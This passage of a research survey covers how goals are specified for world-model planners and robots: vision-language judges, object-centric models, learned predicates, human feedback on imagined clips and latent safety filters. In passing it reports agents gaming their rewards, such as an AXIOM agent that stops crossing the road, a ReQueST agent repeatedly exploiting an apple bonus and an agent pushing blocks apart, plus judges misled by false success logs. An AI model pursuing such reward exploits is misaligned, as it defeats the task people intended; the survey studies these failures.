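Instead of using its latent space, a planner could use a vision-language model to score how well an image matches the instruction. Barbeau and colleagues tested this with the true dynamics by running every candidate plan in the simulator and scoring the resulting images. LAGO had to rely on its own predictions instead of the simulator.

| Source of the score | Kingdom, 6 steps | OGBench Scene |
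|---|---|---|
| PE-Core, a general model | 6% | 0% |
| LIV, trained on robot recordings | 9% | 13% |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 53% | 49% |
| LAGO | 97% | 55% |

The simulator made no prediction errors, so the low scores in Kingdom probably come from poor matching between images and sentences. On Scene, the gap between LAGO and the fine-tuned LIV is about as large as the uncertainty in the results. Fine-tuning helped a lot, which suggests that even a broadly trained model needs paired examples from the environment.

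Earlier work had found a possible reason for such failures. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that match scores have several peaks and can rise and fall sharply when a robot's pose changes only slightly, so a search can easily stop at the wrong peak. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Agents trained only on such scores also earned more of the true reward, and they showed no sign of exploiting errors in the scores within their training budget.

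A larger model that reasons about progress may give better scores, but it is slow. Robo-Dopamine, one such model, takes about 0.45 seconds per image. LAGO considers 3,000 candidate plans for each decision, so scoring one image per plan, one at a time, would take about 23 minutes. The approach is more practical with few candidates. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a vision-language critic ranks the imagined results of several action sequences, and the robot carries out the top-ranked sequence.

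### How often vision-language judges are wrong

A judge can also work more slowly, by scoring whole episodes as a reward for training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes, with progress scored from 1 to 5. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the smallest average error, 0.67 points. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91. The researchers then used both to train a real robot arm, with these success rates over 20 trials:

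| Source of reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A difference of a quarter of a point in average error accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the trained policy's performance in simulation.

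The simpler question of whether a robot succeeded is still hard to answer. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between small parts, none exceeded 0.60. Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best model's average by only 2.3 points. Newer models may do better, but fine-tuning didn't reliably help. All five specialised detectors scored below the models they were built from.

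The judge also tends to mistake failure for success. In one episode the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the judge wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a similar bias when it asked models to explain the outcomes of robot attempts. The best model averaged 52%, and some models reported contact in more than half the cases where the gripper had touched nothing. This bias is dangerous in a reward because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the false reward, as with Dreamer's reward head.

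### Judging imagined outcomes

When a world model generates the video, the judge may assess the video correctly even if it doesn't show what would happen in the real world. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore measures the judge's errors separately from errors in the video. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robots on imagined video and uses GPT-4o's verdict, 0 or 1, as the reward. The prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artefacts.

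Some artefacts look like success. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs its judge to penalise objects that move without proper contact, objects that keep sliding towards the goal after the gripper has left, and goal states that appear after a sudden jump. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the imagined wrist-camera view had so many artefacts that including it made the success scores worse.

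Fine-tuning can help when the videos and the scoring rules are known in advance. The judge in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was two levels off on fewer than 1%. The scores cover video quality and physical realism as well as task success. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) found that judges agreed on simple tasks but differed more on tasks involving contact, stacking or precise positions.

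### The same goal in different words

Unlike a symbolic goal such as "row 3, column 5", a goal stated in a sentence can give different results depending on its phrasing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found that rewording an instruction could change a reward model's verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) showed that adding false reports of success alongside the video led open-weight Qwen judges to accept most near misses, but hardly changed the GPT and Claude judges' verdicts on single clips.

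The problem occurs even in a very simple world. *GridWM-Judge* tested 13 models on MiniGrid episodes and found that their verdicts changed with the wording, the order of the evidence and the way the grid was drawn. Models that were better at predicting the next observation weren't necessarily more consistent. Some weak models were consistent only because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

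Barbeau and colleagues tested LAGO's tolerance to rewording on recordings from LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks. LAGO predicted the final state from an instruction, and the prediction counted as correct if the right task's final state was the closest to it of about nine candidates. It was always correct for the original instructions, but only 57% of the time for the most distant rewordings, such as "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner" for "put the moka pot on the stove". Adding 310,000 clips with descriptions but no actions raised this to 76%, and a model four times as large reached 87%. So more clips with descriptions help, even if they don't come from the same robot. The test didn't measure whether a robot could then do the task.

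Policies that follow instructions directly have the same weakness. On *LIBERO-Para*, rewording the instructions lowered success by 23 to 52 percentage points, and renaming an object was especially harmful.

### What the sentence leaves out

The instruction "close the drawer" doesn't specify where the robot's arm should end up, how fast the drawer should move or what should happen to the cube beside it. This is an advantage over a goal image, which also fixes the arm's pose. But a planner needs a definite target, so something has to supply the missing details. The prompt in *D&A* (2026) instructs the judge to fill them in first by describing exactly what the scene would look like if the task were finished.

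LAGO's demonstrations supply details that the instruction leaves out. The instruction "reach the villager" doesn't mention water, but the expert knights walked around it, so the subgoals lead around it too. The demonstrations also make the robot arm part of the goal again, because LAGO's targets are full DINOv2 encodings. Sakib and colleagues found that the robot can account for most of the squared distance between such encodings. Someone who reads only the instruction can't tell which of these details the planner will treat as part of the goal.

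The training loss also causes a problem when an instruction allows several outcomes. If half of the demonstrations of "put the cube in a cup" end at one cup and half at another, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average of the two final latent states. Like the sum of distances to two goal pictures, this puts the target between the acceptable outcomes, and the average may not correspond to any real situation. The instruction allows any cup, but a predictor that outputs a single target can lose that meaning. Barbeau and colleagues don't report a test of such a case.

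Language still lets a person specify a wider range of goals than images do. Kingdom has 30 goals, many of them relations such as "left of the dragon", and LAGO can apply them to layouts it has never seen. No single image could specify such a relation for every layout. *RM-VLM* (2026) goes further by breaking a task description into separate statements that a vision-language model can check against images. One statement is that a red box or ball is close and centred in front of the agent. The system can also use the negation of a statement, which is hard to show in a picture. This brings back something like a symbolic state, although each named variable is only as reliable as the model that extracts it from the image.

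An instruction also stays the same when someone replaces the encoder, but LAGO would have to relearn from the demonstrations which latent states the words refer to. It can't learn this for situations the demonstrations never show. If they included no griffin and a user typed "reach the left of the griffin", LAGO would still produce five subgoals, but they might have nothing to do with a griffin.

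## AXIOM: objects recovered from pixels

A goal such as "the ball touches the paddle" should be easier to write for an object-centric model, whose latent state has a separate entry for each object. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes an active inference agent of this kind that uses no neural networks and learns simple video games from pixels within 10,000 steps.

### From pixels to objects and motions

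AXIOM treats each pixel of a 210 by 160 image as five numbers, three for its colour and two for its location. It explains the pixels with at most 32 Gaussian clusters, one per object, and adds a cluster when a pixel fits none of the existing ones. Each object's entry then holds ten numbers:

$$x = (\underbrace{p_x, p_y}_{\text{position}},\ \underbrace{c_r, c_g, c_b}_{\text{colour}},\ \underbrace{v_x, v_y}_{\text{velocity}},\ u,\ \underbrace{e_x, e_y}_{\text{size}})$$

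The number $u$ tracks how long the object has been out of view. AXIOM also sorts the entries into types by colour and size, so that what it learns about one red car applies to other red cars.

To predict motion, AXIOM builds up a library of linear rules, $x_t = D_l\,x_{t-1} + b_l$, that all objects share. For example, one rule adds an object's velocity to its position in free flight, and another reverses its vertical velocity when it bounces off the floor.

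Another part of the model picks the rule by predicting which motion comes next from the object's position, velocity and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action. It also predicts the reward that will follow. At first this part learns from single events, such as one missed ball at one spot. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge similar events, and after a few misses it can predict that missing the ball anywhere along the bottom of the screen loses a point.

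The ten numbers keep their meaning because the researchers fixed by hand how position, colour and size relate to the pixels. Rotating the latent space, as in the grid example, would put the clusters in the wrong places on the screen. Only the order of the entries and the numbering of the types are arbitrary.

### The goal is still a reward

Despite its readable entries, AXIOM gets its goal the way Dreamer does. The game returns a reward of +1 or −1 when something good or bad happens, and AXIOM learns which situations lead to which reward. To act, it imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions and scores each one by

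$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{31} \gamma^\tau\big(\hat r_\tau + \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_\tau\big)$$

where $\hat r_\tau$ is the predicted reward, $\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_\tau$ is the information the agent expects to gain about its model, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. (The paper's main formula gives the information term the opposite sign, but its appendix and results treat it as a bonus.) Nobody writes a preference over the object entries.

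Unlike Dreamer's reward head, the entries give a person a map of what the agent has learned to seek or avoid. In Impact, a version of Breakout, Heins and colleagues plotted the situations in which AXIOM expects to gain or lose points. The expected losses lie along the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball.

### Results on Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues built their own benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which has ten games with plain, single-colour shapes. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, an agent that learns quickly without a world model. These are the total rewards over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs:

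| Game | What the player does | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | Play Pong | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 |
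| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM has the highest average in six games, though in Bounce and Impact its lead over Dreamer is small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's text describes it as better or on par in every game, but in Cross and Drive its average is below both baselines. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) calls AXIOM's performance "competitive", which fits the table better. The lead author of that review works at VERSES, the company behind AXIOM.

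AXIOM's advantage in Gold and Hunt is large and seems to last. In Hunt, with ten times as much experience, BBF only caught up with AXIOM's early level, and Dreamer stayed close to random play. AXIOM also has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for this version of Dreamer.

Cross shows a familiar weakness of rewards, which is that an agent can score well without doing the intended task. The player gains a point for reaching the far side and loses one for each collision. The best score in any version of the experiment, −7, came from an AXIOM agent without the information term, which stopped trying to cross after a few collisions.

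The games closely fit AXIOM's assumptions that every object is a patch of one colour, moves in simple ways and interacts mainly with whatever is nearest. AXIOM would probably split a person in a striped shirt into several objects, and it might treat a shadow as another. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave more complex games such as Minecraft to future work. Da Costa and colleagues also list scaling as only partly achieved and transfer to new settings as still to come.

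### Writing "the ball touches the paddle"

AXIOM's entries contain most of what a hand-written goal needs. If $w$ and $h$ are half of an object's width and height, the ball $b$ touches the paddle $q$ when

$$|p_x^b - p_x^q| \le w^b + w^q \quad\text{and}\quad |p_y^b - p_y^q| \le h^b + h^q$$

The size entries are variances, so for a solid rectangle $w = \sqrt{3e_x}$ and $h = \sqrt{3e_y}$. Suppose the ball is at (0.20, 0.86) with $w = h = 0.03$, and the paddle is at (0.10, 0.90) with $w = 0.15$ and $h = 0.02$. Their centres are 0.10 apart horizontally, less than $0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18$, and 0.04 apart vertically, less than $0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05$, so they touch. A planner could check this condition at every step of an imagined rollout instead of using the predicted reward. A fast ball might bounce between two frames, so the condition would need some tolerance.

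AXIOM already has an "interacting" variable, which counts an object as interacting with the nearest other object if their centres are within a set radius (0.075 in the main experiments), whether or not they touch. The ball and paddle above are touching with their centres 0.108 apart, so AXIOM would not count them as interacting. It would count two tiny objects with centres 0.07 apart, even if there were a clear gap between them.

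Checking the condition also requires knowing which entry is the ball. AXIOM's types are only numbers, but a person could look at the colour and size of each type and label one "ball". This takes a minute in a game with four kinds of object, and a vision-language model could perhaps do it too. If there are two balls of the same type, the person also has to say which one they mean.

Keeping that label attached to the right object is harder. Halfway through some runs, Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object. In Explode, AXIOM then gave new types to the player's bucket and the bombs, and gave the bomber the player's old type. A goal written for "the player" by its type number would now have applied to the bomber, with no warning. AXIOM's performance dipped, then recovered because the game kept sending rewards, from which it could relearn what each new type does.

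Making AXIOM ignore colour when assigning types prevented the mix-up in Explode, where the objects have different shapes. It didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some of the objects to collect have the same shape as the ones to avoid. Changing squares into circles and triangles caused no trouble in any game, so a label would probably have survived that change.

Heins and colleagues didn't test a hand-written goal, so how well AXIOM would plan towards one is unknown. But specifying such a goal would require fewer additions to AXIOM than to a model with an ordinary latent vector, and a person could check each of them.

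### Latplan: symbols without names

Latplan, an older system that Asai and Fukunaga introduced in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2017), shows that discrete symbols aren't enough by themselves. It learned to turn an image into a list of true-or-false propositions, the format that classical planning software uses. It trained on unlabelled images of puzzles such as the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame. From pairs of images taken before and after a move, it also learned what each move changes. An ordinary search algorithm then found a plan, and a decoder displayed it as a series of pictures.

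The person using Latplan still gave it two images, one of the start and one of the goal. Such a planner normally accepts a partial goal, such as "proposition 7 is true", and ignores everything else, but nobody knew what Latplan's learned propositions stood for. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019), a follow-up, acknowledges that people can't directly check the learned representation against what they know. As with the grid's coordinates, reordering the propositions or swapping true and false would leave every prediction unchanged.

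This restricts the goals a person can express. Suppose someone only wants tile 1 in the top left corner. Of the 181,440 reachable arrangements of the 8-puzzle, 20,160 satisfy this goal, but a goal image specifies only one of them. The 2021 paper on Latplan, also titled *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, still lists the restriction to a single goal state as a limitation.

### Predicates with names from a language model

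Recent systems instead start from named predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false, such as "the table is clear" or "the cup is inside the bin". Vision-language models can propose predicates and judge from an image whether each one is true.

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, used both abilities in a system called pix2pred. It learns from a few demonstrations by a person, each divided into named skills such as "grasp" and "wipe":

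1. A vision-language model looks at the images between skills and proposes predicates, often more than 100.
2. It labels each predicate true or false in every image.
3. A search picks a small set of predicates that makes planning efficient, and learns when each skill can be used and which predicates it changes.
4. In a new scene, the vision-language model labels the current images, and a classical planner finds a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

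The selection step matters because many proposals are redundant or hard to label consistently. The system failed completely in simulation when it kept every proposal.

Using a four-legged Spot robot with an arm, pix2pred learned to clear and wipe a table after six demonstrations and to operate a juicer after ten. In tests with new objects, rooms and goals, it produced a correct plan in all 15 table trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 table trials and 5 juicer trials. These figures are for correct plans, not completed tasks, and each combination of task and test had only three trials.

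Athalye and colleagues use the invented predicates to help the robot plan, but they require every goal to use predicates that the user supplied at the start. For the table these included "wiped" and "inside container", so a user could ask for a wiped table with the eraser back in its bin, a combination no demonstration had shown. The user also has to describe each relevant object in words that single it out, such as "blue mop". *ExoPredicator* (2025), a related system, likewise puts the goal predicate in the prompt before the language model proposes others, and it simplifies perception.

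### Learning what a predicate looks like

Methods that ask a vision-language model to label every image are vulnerable to wrong labels. Athalye and colleagues traced all of pix2pred's real-world failures to them. Even a small error rate is enough to cause failures. If a plan depends on 15 labels and each is independently right 98% of the time, all 15 are right only 74% of the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, instead train a small classifier for each predicate. In their system, UniPred, a language model proposes which skills make a predicate true, which make it false and which don't change it. For example, picking up an object makes "the hand is empty" false, putting the object down makes the predicate true, and wiping doesn't change it. The classifier then learns from recorded images to give answers that fit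 this pattern, so nobody has to label the images.

A wrong proposal produces contradictory labels. Suppose the language model proposes that wiping empties the hand. The image taken after the robot wipes the table should then be labelled "empty". But the robot puts the towel down next, so the same image, now taken as the one before that action, should be labelled "not empty". The classifier can do no better than answer 0.5, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per label. UniPred typically accepts a predicate only if its loss is below 0.005. It sends the loss back to the language model, which proposes a different pattern.

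Wang and colleagues tested planning from camera images on two real set-ups, with 20 demonstrations for each. In one, a robot had to put toys in a box and wipe the table, and in the other it had to retrieve objects from behind obstacles. These are the success rates on new scenes:

| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| IVNTR, which searches for predicates without a language model | 90% | 96% |
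| Pix2pred, given the right predicates | 33% | 18% |
| Pix2pred, also given some correct labels | 73% | 87% |
| Vision-language model planning directly, with demonstrations | 0% | 13% |

Pix2pred couldn't plan at all here with the predicates it proposed, because they didn't include "hand empty". Its scores rose steeply when the researchers supplied some of the correct labels, which again points to labelling as the main problem. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the scenes were more cluttered and the vision-language model was GPT-4o instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are old, and current ones may label such scenes better.

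IVNTR did almost as well as UniPred once Wang and colleagues gave it UniPred's method for choosing among predicates. The trained classifiers therefore seem to account for most of the accuracy. The language model seems mainly to save time, since UniPred learned three to four times faster than IVNTR in three simulated tasks.

When the real robot carried out UniPred's plans, it scored 0.78 on table cleaning and 0.87 on retrieval, where 1 means success on the first attempt every time. A person choosing the robot's skills scored 0.87 and 0.95, so some of the shortfall comes from the robot's perception and movements. Most of UniPred's other failures came from wrong labels in situations unlike the demonstrations.

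However, training classifiers this way weakens the link to language. A learned predicate may have a name like "P_toy_table_0", and its meaning depends on which skills change it. A classifier could not distinguish two properties that always change together in the demonstrations. If the robot only puts toys in the box, "the toy is in the box" and "the toy is off the table" fit the recordings equally well, but only the second is true when a toy falls on the floor. UniPred avoids this problem for the goal by having a person supply the goal predicates, as pix2pred does.

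The robot must still label goal predicates reliably when it acts. If it mislabels "hand empty", it may attempt an impossible grasp, notice the failure and plan again. If it wrongly labels "table wiped" as true, it has no reason to continue and leaves the table dirty.

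## ReQueST: human judgements of imagined behaviour

A person can supply a predicate such as "table wiped" because they know in advance what a wiped table looks like. Other preferences, such as careful driving, are easy for most people to recognise but hard to write down as a formula.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for such cases called ReQueST:

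1. A world model trains on recordings without rewards.
2. A search through the model finds imagined trajectories that are worth asking about.
3. A person labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe".
4. Four small networks, which together form the reward model, learn to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
5. A planner chooses actions with high predicted reward.

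The predicted reward is the average of the three labels' values, weighted by their probabilities. In a car-racing game, a good step was worth 10, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. If the networks give these labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the reward is 1.9. With these values, even a step that is 90% likely to be unsafe and 10% likely to be good has a slightly positive reward. The person's labels therefore don't determine how much safety matters, which the designer still sets by hand through these values.

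### Which futures to show

Ideally, the search would pick the trajectories whose labels would most improve the agent, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task. Reddy and colleagues used four substitutes:

- **Highest uncertainty.** The four networks disagree most about these trajectories, so a label is likely to change the predictions.
- **Highest predicted reward.** If the reward model has a false reward like those in Dreamer's reward head, these trajectories expose it before a planner can pursue it.
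- **Lowest predicted reward.** Unsafe situations are rare in ordinary recordings, so the search has to look for them.
- **Greatest novelty.** These trajectories are far from everything labelled so far. They help early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

The search maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$, where $J$ is one of the four criteria and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the world model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories realistic, and a small one allows stranger and possibly more informative ones. In the racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best.

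The best-known result comes from a simpler task, in which a dot had to reach a goal region without entering a trap. The dot started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. At first the reward model wrongly predicted high rewards beyond the goal. The queries with the highest predicted reward fell in that region, and the user's neutral labels corrected the error. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real trajectories in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

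This result shows the benefit of asking about places the agent hasn't visited, but it doesn't test whether a learned world model can depict them, because the researchers wrote the dot's dynamics by hand and each query was a single position that could be anywhere on the map. The "user" was also a program that knew the true reward. The racing game did use a world model learned from images, and ReQueST beat the same kinds of baseline there too. Leaving out the lowest-reward queries reduced its performance most.

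### Real people and a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with people. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors, who were told not to fall, spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model. Feedback on imagined clips took another 10 hours. The contractors drew a curve under each 50-frame clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, instead of choosing labels. They drew 500 curves for clips of random actions, then 200 for clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

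The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent with the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, even in its best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations, and all of those during training were mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had marked being near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away without a world model trained on falls.

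That depends on danger being visible as it approaches. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, and Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work in such cases.

In another version of the arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so it learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the contractors' curves, which marked going near the blocks as bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. But people can discourage this kind of tampering only if they recognise it.

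The curves in ReQueST rewarded the agent for being close to an apple, so its best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 for when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes exploited this bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again.

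### Comparing two clips

Drawing a curve requires a person to use numbers consistently, and Rahtz and colleagues found that distances to apples were hard to judge. It is easier to say which of two clips is better. The standard way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total predicted rewards of clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

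$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. Suppose the first clip has predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the second has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, so the model gives the first clip a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. In the second case, training raises the second clip's total relative to the first's and eventually makes it the larger of the two.

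The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 5 to both leaves it at 0.73, so someone comparing the clips can't indicate that both are fine or that both are terrible.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) deal with part of this problem by also asking whether each clip is safe. Their method, DROPJ, uses the answers to set the target for $P$. If only one clip is safe, its target is 1. If both are safe, the preferred clip's target is 0.75. $P$ reaches 0.75 when the totals differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, but it never reaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. Two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, so the model still can't learn from that comparison that both are bad.

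DROPJ also omits ReQueST's search for informative trajectories. In the racing game, a person instead drove inside the world model with the arrow keys for five minutes, sometimes onto the grass on purpose, and then spent about 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of clips from those drives. In the same tests, ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model, plus 102 minutes of labelling.

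The evidence that clips from a human driver also produce better driving is weak (p = 0.06 when the type of label was the same). The evidence for the safety question is stronger. Agents trained with it spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on plain comparisons, though they scored fewer points because they slowed down for bends. When a second person labelled the clips, the resulting agent averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass in ten trials. A standard agent with the true reward reached about 2,800 points, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. (DROPJ's own training wasn't entirely free of danger either, since its world model learned from 600 recordings that included some deliberately unsafe driving.)

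The learned preference partly depended on colour. The agent still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. DROPJ's reward model would also need refitting after a change of encoder, because it takes latent states as input. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model takes decoded images, so it might keep working with a new world model that produces similar-looking images.

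### When the imagined clip is wrong

Imagined clips let people judge a crash without one having to happen, but they can also show impossible events. In Rahtz and colleagues' clips, apples faded in and out. The contractors had instructions to treat a half-visible apple as absent and to draw a reward of zero when the picture was too blurry to follow, but the predicted rewards still fluctuated as apples appeared and disappeared.

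In DROPJ, two people each reviewed 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped the same 172 because of visual errors or because the right answer was unclear. Where both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved danger and 23% of the rest. The low disagreement about danger matters because, when the researchers deliberately corrupted those answers, the agent's driving broke down once more than about 15% were wrong.

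A person can skip an obviously broken clip, but a clear, convincing clip of something impossible is more of a problem. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. Someone asked which route did better at the task may well choose the first, and the reward model then learns to give high reward to the world model's mistake.

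RENEW asks which of two clips is more realistic and uses the answer to correct the world model's dynamics. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that $R_0$ and $R_1$ become the log-probabilities that the world model gives to the two clips. RENEW asks mostly about situations where several copies of the model disagree, which is similar to ReQueST's uncertainty criterion. In 10 by 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were random.

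A program that knew the true dynamics gave all these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch, since it took about a million of them to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions. They look more useful for repairing a model that already works fairly well. Someone using ReQueST or DROPJ could ask both questions about each pair and keep the answer about the task only if both clips are realistic.

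### Safety constraints in latent space

Adding up rewards is a poor way to express "never do this". In ReQueST's racing game, for example, one good step outweighs nine unsafe ones. A latent safety filter keeps the constraint separate from the goal by checking each action the agent's usual policy proposes and replacing the dangerous ones.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, a 2025 paper, describes how to build one from labelled images. A classifier learns from images of failures, such as a spilled bag, to give each latent state $z$ a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the failure has happened. A second network then learns from imagined rollouts how bad things will get if the robot does its best to stay safe. Without discounting, that value is

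$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ is the latent dynamics. Suppose a bag is still upright, but the margins along the best available escape are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. Then $V = -0.1$, and it is already too late. If another escape has margins of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, $V$ rises to 0.3 and the bag can still be saved. The filter steps in when a proposed action would lead to a state with a negative value.

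That classifier uses one fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply, after training, a picture of what must not happen. The margin then depends on how similar the current latent state is to the encoded picture.

This has the same problem as LEXA's goal images, because the picture also shows many irrelevant things. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network, the projector, to measure similarity only in what matters. With a simulated car, the filter classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 76% when it used the latent states without the projector. In a test with a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, the sweets were inside the forbidden region less than 2% of the time.

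The projector needs labels, though. For the sweeping task, it learned from 300 recordings labelled with the objects' positions, so those positions define what counts as similar. The user can also set how cautious the filter is by labelling pairs of images as the same failure or not. The system then picks a similarity threshold that should catch a chosen share of matching pairs, 90% in the main robot test. This guarantee covers the similarity score but not the network that looks ahead. The method also assumes that the forbidden picture resembles something in the world model's training data.

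Like Dreamer's reward head, a safety filter can use only the information the encoder keeps. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter has to allow both or block both. For example, a camera image may not show how hot a pan is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that policies can become unsafe when the latent state lacks information the constraint depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three places to add the safety labels: a classifier or projector on top of a frozen world model, the world model's own training loss, or a separate encoder. A classifier or projector can't recover information the frozen encoder has discarded.

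Errors in the learned dynamics can also undermine a filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a world model predicting that a robot will enter a failure region and then jump straight to a safe state, because the situation was unlike its training data. This is the same kind of error as the maze wall, but here it might lead the filter to approve an action that causes real damage.

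### BASALT: build a waterfall and photograph it

MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022, set four tasks without a reward function. One, quoted in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), was to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then move to take a scenic picture of it. The others were to find a cave, pen up animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style without harming the village. An event log like Dreamer 4's could record that the agent poured out water, but not whether the waterfall was beautiful.

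People therefore judged the entries. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. The TrueSkill rating system turned thousands of these choices into scores. In 2022 the judges also had to explain their choices, which helped the organisers filter out careless answers.

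Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the 2022 scores, including those of two expert players:

| Entrant | Waterfall | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert player | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| First expert player | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winner | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Baseline that copies human players | −0.23 | −0.32 |
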